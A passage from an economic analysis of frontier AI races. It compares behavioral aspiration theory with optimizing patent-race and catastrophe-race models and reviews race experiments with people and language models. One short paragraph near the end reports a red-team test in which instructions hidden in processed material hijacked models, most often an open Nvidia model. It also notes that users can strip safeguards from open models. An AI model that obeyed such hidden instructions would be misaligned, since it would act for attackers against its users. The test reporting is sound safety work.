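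Another approach is to test the model against several broad patterns that were not used to build it. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* did this with eight facts from research on industries with few competitors. The simulated companies matched five of them, partly matched two and failed to match one. This is a better test than fitting two market shares, since the model could clearly have failed it.

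For AI developers, the most promising tests concern predictions that hold for almost any parameter values. In the two-developer race, rival-based aspirations imply that the developer behind makes the gamble, regardless of the gambles' size or outcome. Suppose that independent judges, who didn't know the scores, decided which of two companies had made the riskier research bet after each of the five occasions on which OpenAI lost the lead. If the laggard's bet were riskier only half the time, by chance, there would be a 3% probability of the prediction holding all five times. Five cases can therefore fairly test one prediction made in advance, but not a model with seven adjustable parameters.

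The historical version is easier to refute. Developers' scores nearly always rise from one model to the next, so it predicts that developers will almost never take risks in response to a shortfall in capability. Researchers could reject it with a few well-documented cases in which a developer had just beaten its own record, saw a rival do better and then switched to a much less certain research program. If leaders switched to less certain programs as often as laggards do, that would be evidence against the rival-based version.

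## What optimizing race models predict about the firm that is behind

Optimizing race models assume that each firm tries to maximize a specified payoff, whereas simulation models in Cyert and March's tradition show what happens when firms follow a rule of thumb. In a race model, the firms' choices form a Nash equilibrium if no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. Economists treat that equilibrium as the model's prediction.

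In these models, a laggard's best move may be to give up, work harder or gamble, depending on the technology and how the prize is divided.

### A race in which nobody can be behind

Glenn Loury published one of the first models of a patent race in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde revised it in 1980. Several firms look for the same discovery, and the first to make it wins a prize V. In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm pays a cost c for every year it stays in the race. In return it gets a rate of success θ, so a θ of 0.2 means that it would succeed once every five years on average. With an interest rate of r, the race is worth this much to a firm:

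value with no rival = (θV − c) ÷ (r + θ)

value with one equal rival = (θV − c) ÷ (r + 2θ)

The numerator of each fraction is the expected profit from a year of racing. The denominator is the rate at which future years lose value, both because of interest and because a firm may make the discovery and end the race. With a prize of $10 billion, a θ of 0.2, a cost of $0.5 billion a year and interest of 5%, the race is worth $6 billion to a firm on its own and $3.3 billion to a firm with one rival.

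A firm that makes the discovery wins the prize but leaves the race. The discovery is therefore worth $4 billion more to it than continuing to race if it has no rival, and $6.7 billion more if it has one, so competition gives each firm a reason to spend more. In Loury's version, where a firm pays for its whole project at the start, each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows. AI developers pay partly upfront and partly as they go, since they commit to data centers years ahead but can hire researchers or reassign computing power at any time.

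Both versions are memoryless, meaning that past research has no effect on the chance of success. A firm that has failed for ten years and a firm that started yesterday both expect to wait five more years. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected in 1983 that this isn't really a race, because no firm can pull ahead. For the same reason, a memoryless model can't be used to predict what a laggard will do.

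### Why a follower may give up

In Fudenberg and colleagues' first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its research experience. They assumed that one firm alone would make a profit, but that two firms racing to the end would both expect to lose money. If one firm starts even slightly earlier than the other, the later firm drops out immediately.

The argument works backward from a later stage of the race. Once a firm has enough experience, its chance of success is high enough that it would continue even against a rival. The firm with the head start reaches that point first and will never quit after that. The follower would still expect a loss at that stage, so it would have to quit. Because it can foresee this from the beginning, it doesn't invest at all. This holds even though discovery depends partly on luck and the follower's chance of success might be almost as good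 as the leader's.

The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied a race with two stages, in which a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable one. A less experienced firm may get lucky in the first stage and jump ahead, so it may have a reason to stay in the race. A follower may also stay if firms learn about each other's research only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks toward zero, even the smallest head start becomes decisive again.

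Frontier AI looks more like the versions in which a firm that is behind can overtake the leader. The lead changes often, and developers can work on new AI models before outsiders see them. A developer that loses the lead still has reason to continue.

A follower that stays in the race may still make less effort than the leader. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed this in 1987 with a model of a race in which firms choose their effort at every step. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the leader needs one more success and the follower needs two. If the follower has the next success, the firms are tied, which is worth 0.3 to each of them after the costs of the remaining race. The leader tries harder because the next success decides whether it gets 1 or 0.3, a difference of 0.7, while the follower gets either 0.3 or nothing, a difference of only 0.3.

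How much harder depends on what effort costs. Suppose that an effort of x brings x successes a year on average and costs x² ÷ 2 a year. With an interest rate of 11.7%, a tie is then worth 0.3, and the equilibrium is as follows:

| Position | Effort | Chance of the next success |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.70 each | 50% each |
| Leader | 0.48 | 66% |
| Follower | 0.25 | 34% |

The follower must achieve the next success to tie the race, and it then has an even chance of winning. It wins 17% of the time, compared with 25% if both firms made the same effort. The leader also makes less effort than it would in a tie, when the next success decides the race.

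Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, describes the usual outcome of such models as a short, intense battle at the outset, after which the winner completes the project with little competition. This is nearly the opposite of premise 2. In Cyert and March's theory a shortfall leads the firm to search, whereas in Harris and Vickers's model the firm that is behind rationally reduces its effort.

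Meta spent heavily on catching up after Llama 4, which doesn't fit the prediction that a discouraged laggard spends less. But AI development has no agreed final step that ends the race. A developer two steps behind today may expect a new training method to make the old steps irrelevant, or expect second place to be profitable. An optimizing firm with those expectations could spend as much as Meta did.

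### Why a follower may work harder

Doraszelski doubted that laggards usually give way. When the chip company Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor in 2000, Intel promised to match it the following year and then regain the lead. After Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. These cases would fit an aspiration level set by a rival, but Doraszelski asked whether optimizing firms could behave the same way.

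In his model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends both on its current effort and on the knowledge it has built up from past effort. The firm's reason to spend has two parts:

reason to spend = λ × (prize − value of staying in the race) + value of more knowledge

Here λ is how much a unit of effort raises the chance of an immediate discovery. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and staying in the race is worth 6 to a knowledgeable leader and 2 to a follower, so winning now would improve the leader's position by 4 and the follower's by 8. The leader's stock of knowledge also gives it a good chance of success even if it does little today. The follower eventually works harder than the leader.

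In Doraszelski's model, a leader that eases off and a follower that speeds up are both maximizing, though an outsider might well conclude that the leader was satisfied and the follower was not. However, the follower may work less than the leader in the early stages if each addition to knowledge is more useful than the one before. This could be true of AI, since better models can help with research on the next ones.

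Optimizing leaders may also hold back because they already earn money from the product that an invention would replace. Jennifer Reinganum analyzed this motive in 1983. If a leader earns 60 from its present product and either firm could earn 100 from a better one, the invention is worth 40 to the leader and 100 to a newcomer that earns nothing. The leader also has a reason to pursue the invention, since it would lose most of its 60 if the newcomer succeeded first. When nobody can predict who will succeed or when, the motive to hold back can be stronger.

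Some field evidence supports Reinganum. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the makers of computer disk drives, an industry in which it is unusually easy to see who is ahead. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, controlling for technological opportunity, financing constraints, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among drives that a company made for its own computers and where there were many entrants. This fits an explanation based on rivalry, which probably matters less in those cases.

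Lerner's finding would also make sense if managers judged themselves by the leader. A division that makes drives only for its own company has less reason to compare itself with outsiders, so a social aspiration would matter less there too. More innovation also doesn't necessarily mean more research risk, since a firm could catch up by adopting designs that others had proved. The study is good evidence that laggards don't usually give up in a race of this kind, but it doesn't show why.

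Igami estimated an economic model of disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to study why established companies moved to a new generation of drives later than newcomers did. In a draft of the study, the fear of taking sales from their own older products explained at least 51% of the delay. The established companies were slow even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. Igami assumed that the companies were optimizing, so the estimate isn't evidence that they were.

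Google in 2022 is the most obvious case among AI developers, because a chatbot that answered questions could have taken business from its search engine. OpenAI had no search business to lose. Google's delay in releasing a chatbot can therefore be explained without assuming that it was satisfied with its position.

### Gambling as the best move

In the models so far, firms choose only how hard to try. If they can also choose how widely their possible results vary, a firm that is behind may prefer a gamble simply because second place is worth little.

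Suppose that every customer buys from the developer with the best model, and that a laggard is 3 points behind a rival whose score stays fixed. The two-project calculation then applies with the rival's score in place of the goal, so the new approach gives the laggard a far better chance of taking the lead than routine work does. The leader also wants to have the best model, but its best choice is routine work. If the laggard's score is the one that stays fixed, routine work almost certainly keeps the leader in front, whereas the new approach would do so only 77% of the time.

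This result depends on how the prize is divided. Suppose instead that each developer earns $1 billion for every point of capability. On average, routine work now brings in $1 billion and the new approach brings in nothing, so an optimizing laggard does routine work no matter how far behind it is. A manager whose goal is to match the leader would still choose the new approach. The AI market is presumably somewhere between these cases, because the best model attracts attention and customers but cheaper models also sell.

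In a longer race, a laggard has to consider whether a gamble now would leave it worse off later. Luís Cabral gave conditions in 2003 under which the leader still chooses the safer method and the laggard the riskier one. In 2007, Axel Anderson and Cabral modeled two players whose choices affect only how much the gap between them varies, not how it changes on average. In their model, patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. They also found a condition under which both players take risks while the race is close, which soon produces a clear leader.

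To overtake the leader, a laggard must also make a different bet. Suppose the laggard is 3 points behind and a new method has a 50% chance of adding 5 points. If both developers try the same method and it either works for both or fails for both, the gap stays the same. If they try different methods with independent chances of success, the laggard overtakes when its method works and the leader's fails, which happens 25% of the time. Copying the leader narrows the gap only when the leader has something the laggard lacks.

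Riskier bets by laggards therefore do not by themselves favor the behavioral theory. Premise 3 is somewhat safer, though, because two quite different theories can lead to it. But anyone who wants to discourage the gambling needs to know which theory is right. A market with room for several developers would help if laggards gamble because only the winner earns anything, but it might change very little if they gamble because managers can't bear to be below a rival on a leaderboard.

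### Races with a shared danger

Several economists and philosophers have built race models of AI development in which going faster can cause a disaster that hurts everyone. Firms in these models choose their speed or safety, but not how widely their research results vary, so the models bear mainly on whether falling behind makes development more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. A number called enmity, the same for all teams, measures how much each team minds a rival's success. With an enmity of 1, a team considers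 a rival's successful AI as bad as a disaster.

How much risk teams take depends heavily on what they know about their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and there is no danger. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability, and the chance of disaster is 33%. A weaker team therefore takes more risk, although it can only guess that it is behind.

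If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 42%, and now the leader's choice is what matters:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team could match the leader's score only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make disaster certain, so it doesn't try. A larger lead allows the leader to be more careful. On this account, the danger is greatest when two developers are almost level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in June 2026, and a developer as far behind as Meta was after Llama 4 poses no threat.

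Leaderboards look dangerous under both theories. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public information lets the leader work out exactly how little safety it needs to stay ahead. In the behavioral theory, managers can adopt a rival's score as their target, and falling short of it can lead them to take more risks.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and raises the danger. Each firm decides only once, so none can react to falling behind.

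There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that AGI without a disaster is worth 40 to the winner. If a firm stays out, the others race anyway and the chance of disaster is 30%, so its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 32% and it has a one-in-four chance of being first. Even being first has a negative expected value of −4.8 (68% of 40, minus 32% of 100). But the firm's expected loss from joining is 25.2 (32% of 100, minus a quarter of 68% of 40), which is smaller than its expected loss of 30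 from staying out.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on both speed and safety. An optimizing firm can therefore respond to slack by taking more care, which the behavioral theory does not rule out.

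*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed and choose only when to stop for good. The chance of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is and disappears once both have stopped. Roughly, a firm wants to continue as long as the percentage growth in its profits would exceed the chance of disaster. If another month would add 3% to profits and carry a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues.

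When each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped, the race always ends before the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen, which is the most optimistic assumption it could make about its own position. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns late that the other has stopped, each would like to be the second to stop, and if the delay is long enough, they may go on forever. They may also go on forever if each thinks it likely enough that the other is irrational and will never stop.

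Firms can slow down and speed up again in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Both see each other's capability, and a safety threshold rises steadily as safety research progresses. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Whether the firms can hold back depends on how dangerous it is to race, which the model sums up in one number called the effective hazard:

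- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not;
- from there up to (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both possible;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

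In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait for it. This looks like satisficing, but the leader waits because it expects both firms to move carefully once they are level, not because it is satisfied with being ahead. Against a rival that would race regardless, the leader may do better to keep going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader's payoff is 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it races.

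In this model, the laggard's haste is harmless until the laggard overtakes the leader, because the danger depends only on the leader. This result is the most direct challenge to the idea that falling behind makes AI more dangerous. It rests on the assumption that a second, slightly weaker system adds no risk, which seems doubtful for accidents and misuse. A laggard that has cut its testing could also be more dangerous than a careful leader, but the model excludes this possibility because both firms rely on the same safety threshold.

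When developers can hide new models for a while before releasing them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. At some levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay before release is short enough.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure why developers race. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They keep that share constant from when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

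The companies go faster because each hopes to win the commercial prize and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize, after averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed. That share falls to 44% if racing is instead assumed to carry a 25% chance of catastrophe.

These figures are limited evidence about real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how strong the motive to win would have to be for optimizing companies to behave that way, but not whether real companies optimize. It also keeps the share each company spends on research constant, so a company that falls behind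 can't respond.

Both theories suggest that sharing research would calm the race. Gan notes that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Cyert and March's theory, if companies had equal models, none would fall short of the others. Neither result would hold if companies withheld their best ideas.

### Where the two theories part

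Since both theories can accommodate a laggard that gambles, a useful test needs a situation in which they lead to different behavior. Six such situations stand out:

| Situation | Behavioral theory | Optimizing race models |
|---|---|---|
| The leader misses its own target | It searches as if it were behind | It carries on unless its prospects have changed |
| A result slips from just above the aspiration level to just below | Behavior changes noticeably | Behavior barely changes |
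| A rival releases a model that everyone expected | The firm reacts afterwards | The firm has already reacted |
| The prize doubles | Little changes unless goals do | Effort rises, and expensive gambles become worthwhile |
| The firm receives spare cash | It experiments more and feels shortfalls less | Nothing changes if it could already fund every worthwhile project |
| The gap stays the same for a long time | Risk-taking fades as aspirations adapt | Risk-taking continues while the prize and odds are the same |

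A leader that misses its own target is probably the clearest test case. Suppose a developer has the best model but will miss the date by which it promised investors an automated researcher. If the race doesn't reward keeping promises, missing the date gives an optimizing firm no new reason to gamble. An economist could reply that the developer will lose its next round of funding because it missed the date, so the test works best when managers set a private target that investors never learn about.

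A break in behavior is harder to interpret if the aspiration level coincides with a rival's score, because an optimizing firm's revenue also changes abruptly at that score when customers mostly choose the best model. A break at the firm's own past performance, or at the average of its rivals, would be better evidence for the behavioral theory because customers don't care about those numbers. Bonuses could still explain a break at past performance, since a gamble just below last year's result may be the best choice personally for managers who receive a bonus for beating it.

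An optimizing firm changes its plans when a rival's release differs from what it expected. Suppose OpenAI expects Google's next model to score 153 on Epoch's index. An optimizing OpenAI would revise its plans if the model scored 156, but not if it scored 153, because it had already planned for that score. Managers who respond to shortfalls would react to both scores. OpenAI declared its emergency 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, but this supports the behavioral theory only if Gemini was about as good as OpenAI had expected.

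Suppose that the new approach in the two-project example costs $2 billion more than routine work. For a laggard 3 points behind, it raises the chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, so it is worth the extra money if the prize is more than about $10 billion. An optimizing firm would take the gamble only if the market is large enough. For managers who want to reach a goal, the size of the gap matters more than the size of the market. The AI market has grown so quickly that either theory could explain bolder bets in recent years.

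Spare cash is the least decisive of the six. Young companies often can't borrow against research, so even an optimizing firm may have to drop a good project when money is short and resume it when an investor arrives. The clearest evidence would come from a firm that can borrow easily, like Meta or Google. If such a firm had an unexpectedly good year for advertising and then approved more projects with low odds of success, the behavioral theory would explain that better than an optimizing model would.

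Whether risk-taking fades depends on how the shortfall arose. Suppose a developer aimed for 153 to match its rival but reached only 150, and both companies' scores then stay the same. Under Cyert and March's rule, with the weights from the OpenAI example, its shortfall shrinks from 3 points to 2.1 and then 1.7, approaching 1.5. If the developer had instead been content with 150 when its rival jumped to 153, its shortfall would grow from 0.9 to 1.3 as managers got used to the higher standard, also approaching 1.5. An optimizing firm would adjust once in each case. It might later stop gambling because several gambles had failed, and researchers could mistake this for a fading aspiration unless they also knew what its managers believed.

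### Whether competition makes firms optimize

A defender of the optimizing models might accept everything Cyert and March found inside companies and still say that economists can predict an industry's behavior without knowing how the people in it think. Friedman argued in 1953 that assumptions need not be realistic, and also that competition selects firms that behave as if they maximized profits. A firm may set its prices by calculation, habit or chance. If its choices are close to the most profitable ones, it earns money and grows, and otherwise it shrinks or fails. Armen Alchian had made a similar case in 1950.

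Winter replied in 1964 that selection favors the best behavior only under particular conditions. A firm that makes the best choice by luck grows this year, but being larger doesn't improve next year's choices if those are also luck. For good behavior to spread, firms need stable routines, so that they keep doing what made them successful. Profitable firms must also choose to expand. Finally, some firm must already practice the best behavior, since otherwise selection can only favor the least bad of the behaviors that firms do practice.

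Winter also pointed out that selection tests what firms do, and only in circumstances that occur. Suppose one developer calculates the best response to every situation while another releases a better model every six months. As long as releasing every six months is the best response, both prosper and nobody can tell them apart. When circumstances change, the second developer may do something disastrous, although it has survived every test so far. Nor can anyone tell from industry totals whether firms optimize, since satisficing firms reproduced the broad record of American growth in Winter's later simulations with Nelson.

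Friedman's defense is particularly weak for frontier AI. Selection has had only a few years and a handful of firms to work on, and investors have kept some of those firms going through enormous losses. A company with other income can also stay in the race regardless of how well it develops AI, as Meta did with its advertising revenue. The disk drive industry that Lerner studied had many more firms, and selection had more time to work.

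Competition is even less likely to eliminate firms that misjudge the risk of catastrophe. In the AI race models, each firm decides how much of this risk to accept, and a catastrophe ruins every firm. A developer that accepts too much risk grows faster than a careful one as long as no catastrophe occurs, so competition rewards it until then. No developer has learned from such a catastrophe or gone out of business for misjudging its likelihood. If developers do weigh the risk correctly, it will be because their managers calculated it, and Simon doubted that people could make that kind of calculation.

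## Evidence from race experiments and from AI developers

Outsiders rarely see managers at AI companies weigh speed against danger, so researchers have paid volunteers to make that tradeoff in simplified races. These experiments show how people act when they know the rules and can see a rival's progress. Records of what the companies have done are more direct evidence, but the companies differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which behavior comes from being behind.

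### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more in that round whatever the rival did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after round 5 and after every later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

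The danger fell only on players who won or tied:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

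Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did so. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

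The maximum risk made surprisingly little difference to how people played. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 if the maximum risk is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. People who made the kind of calculation Simon thought unrealistic would have played these two races very differently.

### Whether falling behind made players less careful

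After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, so some of what they found may be due to chance.

Their firmest result is that players choose Unsafe more often when the rival has just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 65% of the time after the rival does (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Even this result is weaker in the type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient is 0.282, which would raise 50% to only 57%, and the p-value is 0.057.

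The evidence about race position is weaker still. In one full version of the regression, which controls for the player's first-round choice, players who are further ahead are less likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.113).

Both coefficients also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression lets the effect of position depend on what the players have just done, and an interaction of +0.466 reverses its sign after a player's own Unsafe move. Adding up the coefficients gives these chances for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time if the race were level:

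| Previous round (player, rival) | Effect of each step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Safe, Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Unsafe, Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so most decisions belong in the lower three rows, where falling behind either makes little difference or goes with more caution. Without the interaction terms, the coefficient was +0.106, so players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this result was also not statistically significant.

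The study's title therefore overstates the findings. People who fell behind after a round of mutual caution may have become less careful, but the data don't show that falling behind generally had this effect. The word "drives" is also too strong, as the researchers acknowledge by calling their estimates associations. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who prefer them will often be leading, even if being ahead doesn't affect their next choice.

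Even a clear result would not have favored the behavioral theory over an optimizing one. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the race lasts nine rounds. Each Unsafe choice then adds 6.7 percentage points to a winner's chance of a setback. The added risk lowers a sure winner's expected payoff by about 7 points, while choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns only 1.4 extra points. A sure loser gains the 1.4 points without that risk, because losers never suffer setbacks. A player who cared only about money would therefore choose Unsafe when hopelessly behind and Safe when comfortably ahead.

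The players were also very different from a company. Each was an individual competing against one rival for a £2 prize, and nobody else suffered if their technology failed. An Unsafe move always brought 1.5 steps of progress, so it was more like skipping tests than trying an uncertain research idea. The experiment therefore doesn't test premise 3. It bears more on whether a laggard cuts corners directly, without turning to bold research first.

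The way players respond to a rival's last move may apply to AI developers better than the way they respond to being ahead or behind. AI companies' safety frameworks already have clauses that allow a similar response to competitors' models. If managers respond as the players did, a careless company could make others less careful even if it is behind them.

An older experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo 2002), tested how much effort people put into a race, using Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader should put in more effort than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were a long way behind, and the race did not become close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, as the model predicts, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as they advanced. A moderate gap therefore didn't discourage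 followers as the model predicts, but this isn't evidence that the gap spurred them on.

### Language models in the same race

Language models would be a cheaper substitute for volunteers if they played like people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but did not reproduce the variety in how people played.

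Claude Opus 5 responded to the danger far more than people did. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when the maximum risk was high. Its choices were closer to those in an evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread through a population. With strong selection, that version predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make selection so weak that a strategy earning 20 points more than another wins a comparison only 55% of the time.

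Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as the title of the human study would suggest. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because players who often choose Unsafe end up in front, as in the human races. Position hardly affected GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

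The wording of the prompt had much larger effects. Changing its description of the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' measured taste for risk had made almost no difference.

It is also unclear whether models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs 17% of the time. If a model can't work out how far behind it is, its choices aren't evidence of how being behind affects them. More capable models may do better on these tests.

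### Copying the leader or gambling

A developer that has fallen behind can imitate the leader, gamble on something new, or compete on another goal such as price or openness. Only gambling fits premise 3, and it is the hardest of the three to find in the record of 2025 and 2026.

AI developers often imitate each other. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that it could get better answers by training a model to reason at length before replying. It kept the details secret, but DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic all released models that reasoned this way between January 20 and February 24, 2025. Some of them had probably begun work on the idea before OpenAI's announcement, but after it they all knew the idea could succeed, which removed much of the research risk.

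A company can take an apparently safe approach and still get a bad result. Meta's Llama 4 models were its first to use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. DeepSeek and others had already used this design successfully, but Llama 4 still left Meta far behind. An outsider who judged research risk only by results would mistake Meta's choice for a gamble.

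xAI may have come closer to gambling with Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The company said it had run reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, on the scale that developers usually reserve for initial training. That was an unusually large bet on one stage. But reinforcement learning was already a familiar method, and other developers were expanding their use of it too.

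As it rebuilt, Meta favored the more familiar approach to AI over the bolder one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if premise 3 described Meta well. In October 2025, its job cuts affected its long-term research laboratory but spared the group building its next language model. A month later, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that he would leave to found a company that builds AI around models of the physical world, because he doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence.

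These cases aren't a fair sample, because failed gambles often stay secret. A developer could have spent a tenth of its computing power on a strange new design without disclosing it. We can say only that the laggards' best-known responses were not especially adventurous.

### Competing on price or openness

A developer without the best model may still offer the best value. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a comparable model. But leaders also cut prices, so a low price isn't a reliable sign that a company is behind.

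Another option is to let anyone download the model, as Meta did with Llama. The economist Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, examined when developers do this. He took 86 models from a Stanford University dataset and compared their scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge on which random guessing earns 25 out of 100. The regression has this form:

chance of open release = constant + β × (model's score − best open model's score) + other factors

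Habibi's estimates of β lie between −0.010 and −0.011, so a model that is 10 points further ahead of the best open model is about 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be roughly 4 to 16. Once he accounted for this lead, the model's score made no further difference.

The regression uses a model's lead over the best open model, not over all rivals. The result suggests that companies are more willing to give away a model when customers could already get something similar for free. It doesn't directly show that laggards choose openness, because a model can be well ahead of every open model and still trail several closed ones.

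OpenAI's behavior in August 2025, after the period Habibi studied, fits this well. It released its first open language models since 2019, and two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable model that it kept closed. Meta also behaved as expected when it began charging for its best models as it caught up, although it also had a large infrastructure bill to pay.

Habibi explains the pattern with a model of firms that maximize profit. A developer that opens its AI model gives up immediate revenue, but outsiders may improve the AI model in ways that help the developer's other products. A company with few such products gains little from those improvements, while a company that owned nearly all such products could make most of the improvements itself. Companies between these extremes should therefore be the most likely to open their AI models. In his data, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about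 20 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, after he controlled for quality.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders do help. Habibi followed about 6,400 language-model researchers on the software site GitHub before and after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, and compared them with 4,800 people who worked on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. He cautions against treating this as strong evidence that the release caused the increase, because that was a busy time for AI research anyway.

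None of this requires an aspiration level. If managers did choose openness because they had fallen short on capability, they would be changing their goal rather than searching for a riskier method. That change could still raise safety risk, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards.

Open models also tend to be easier to manipulate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material a model had to process. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

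### Whether laggards test and document less

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. (It also funded Han's work on the race experiment.) For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to June 3. The table compares the results with those of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December. The highest possible score is 4.3.

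| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
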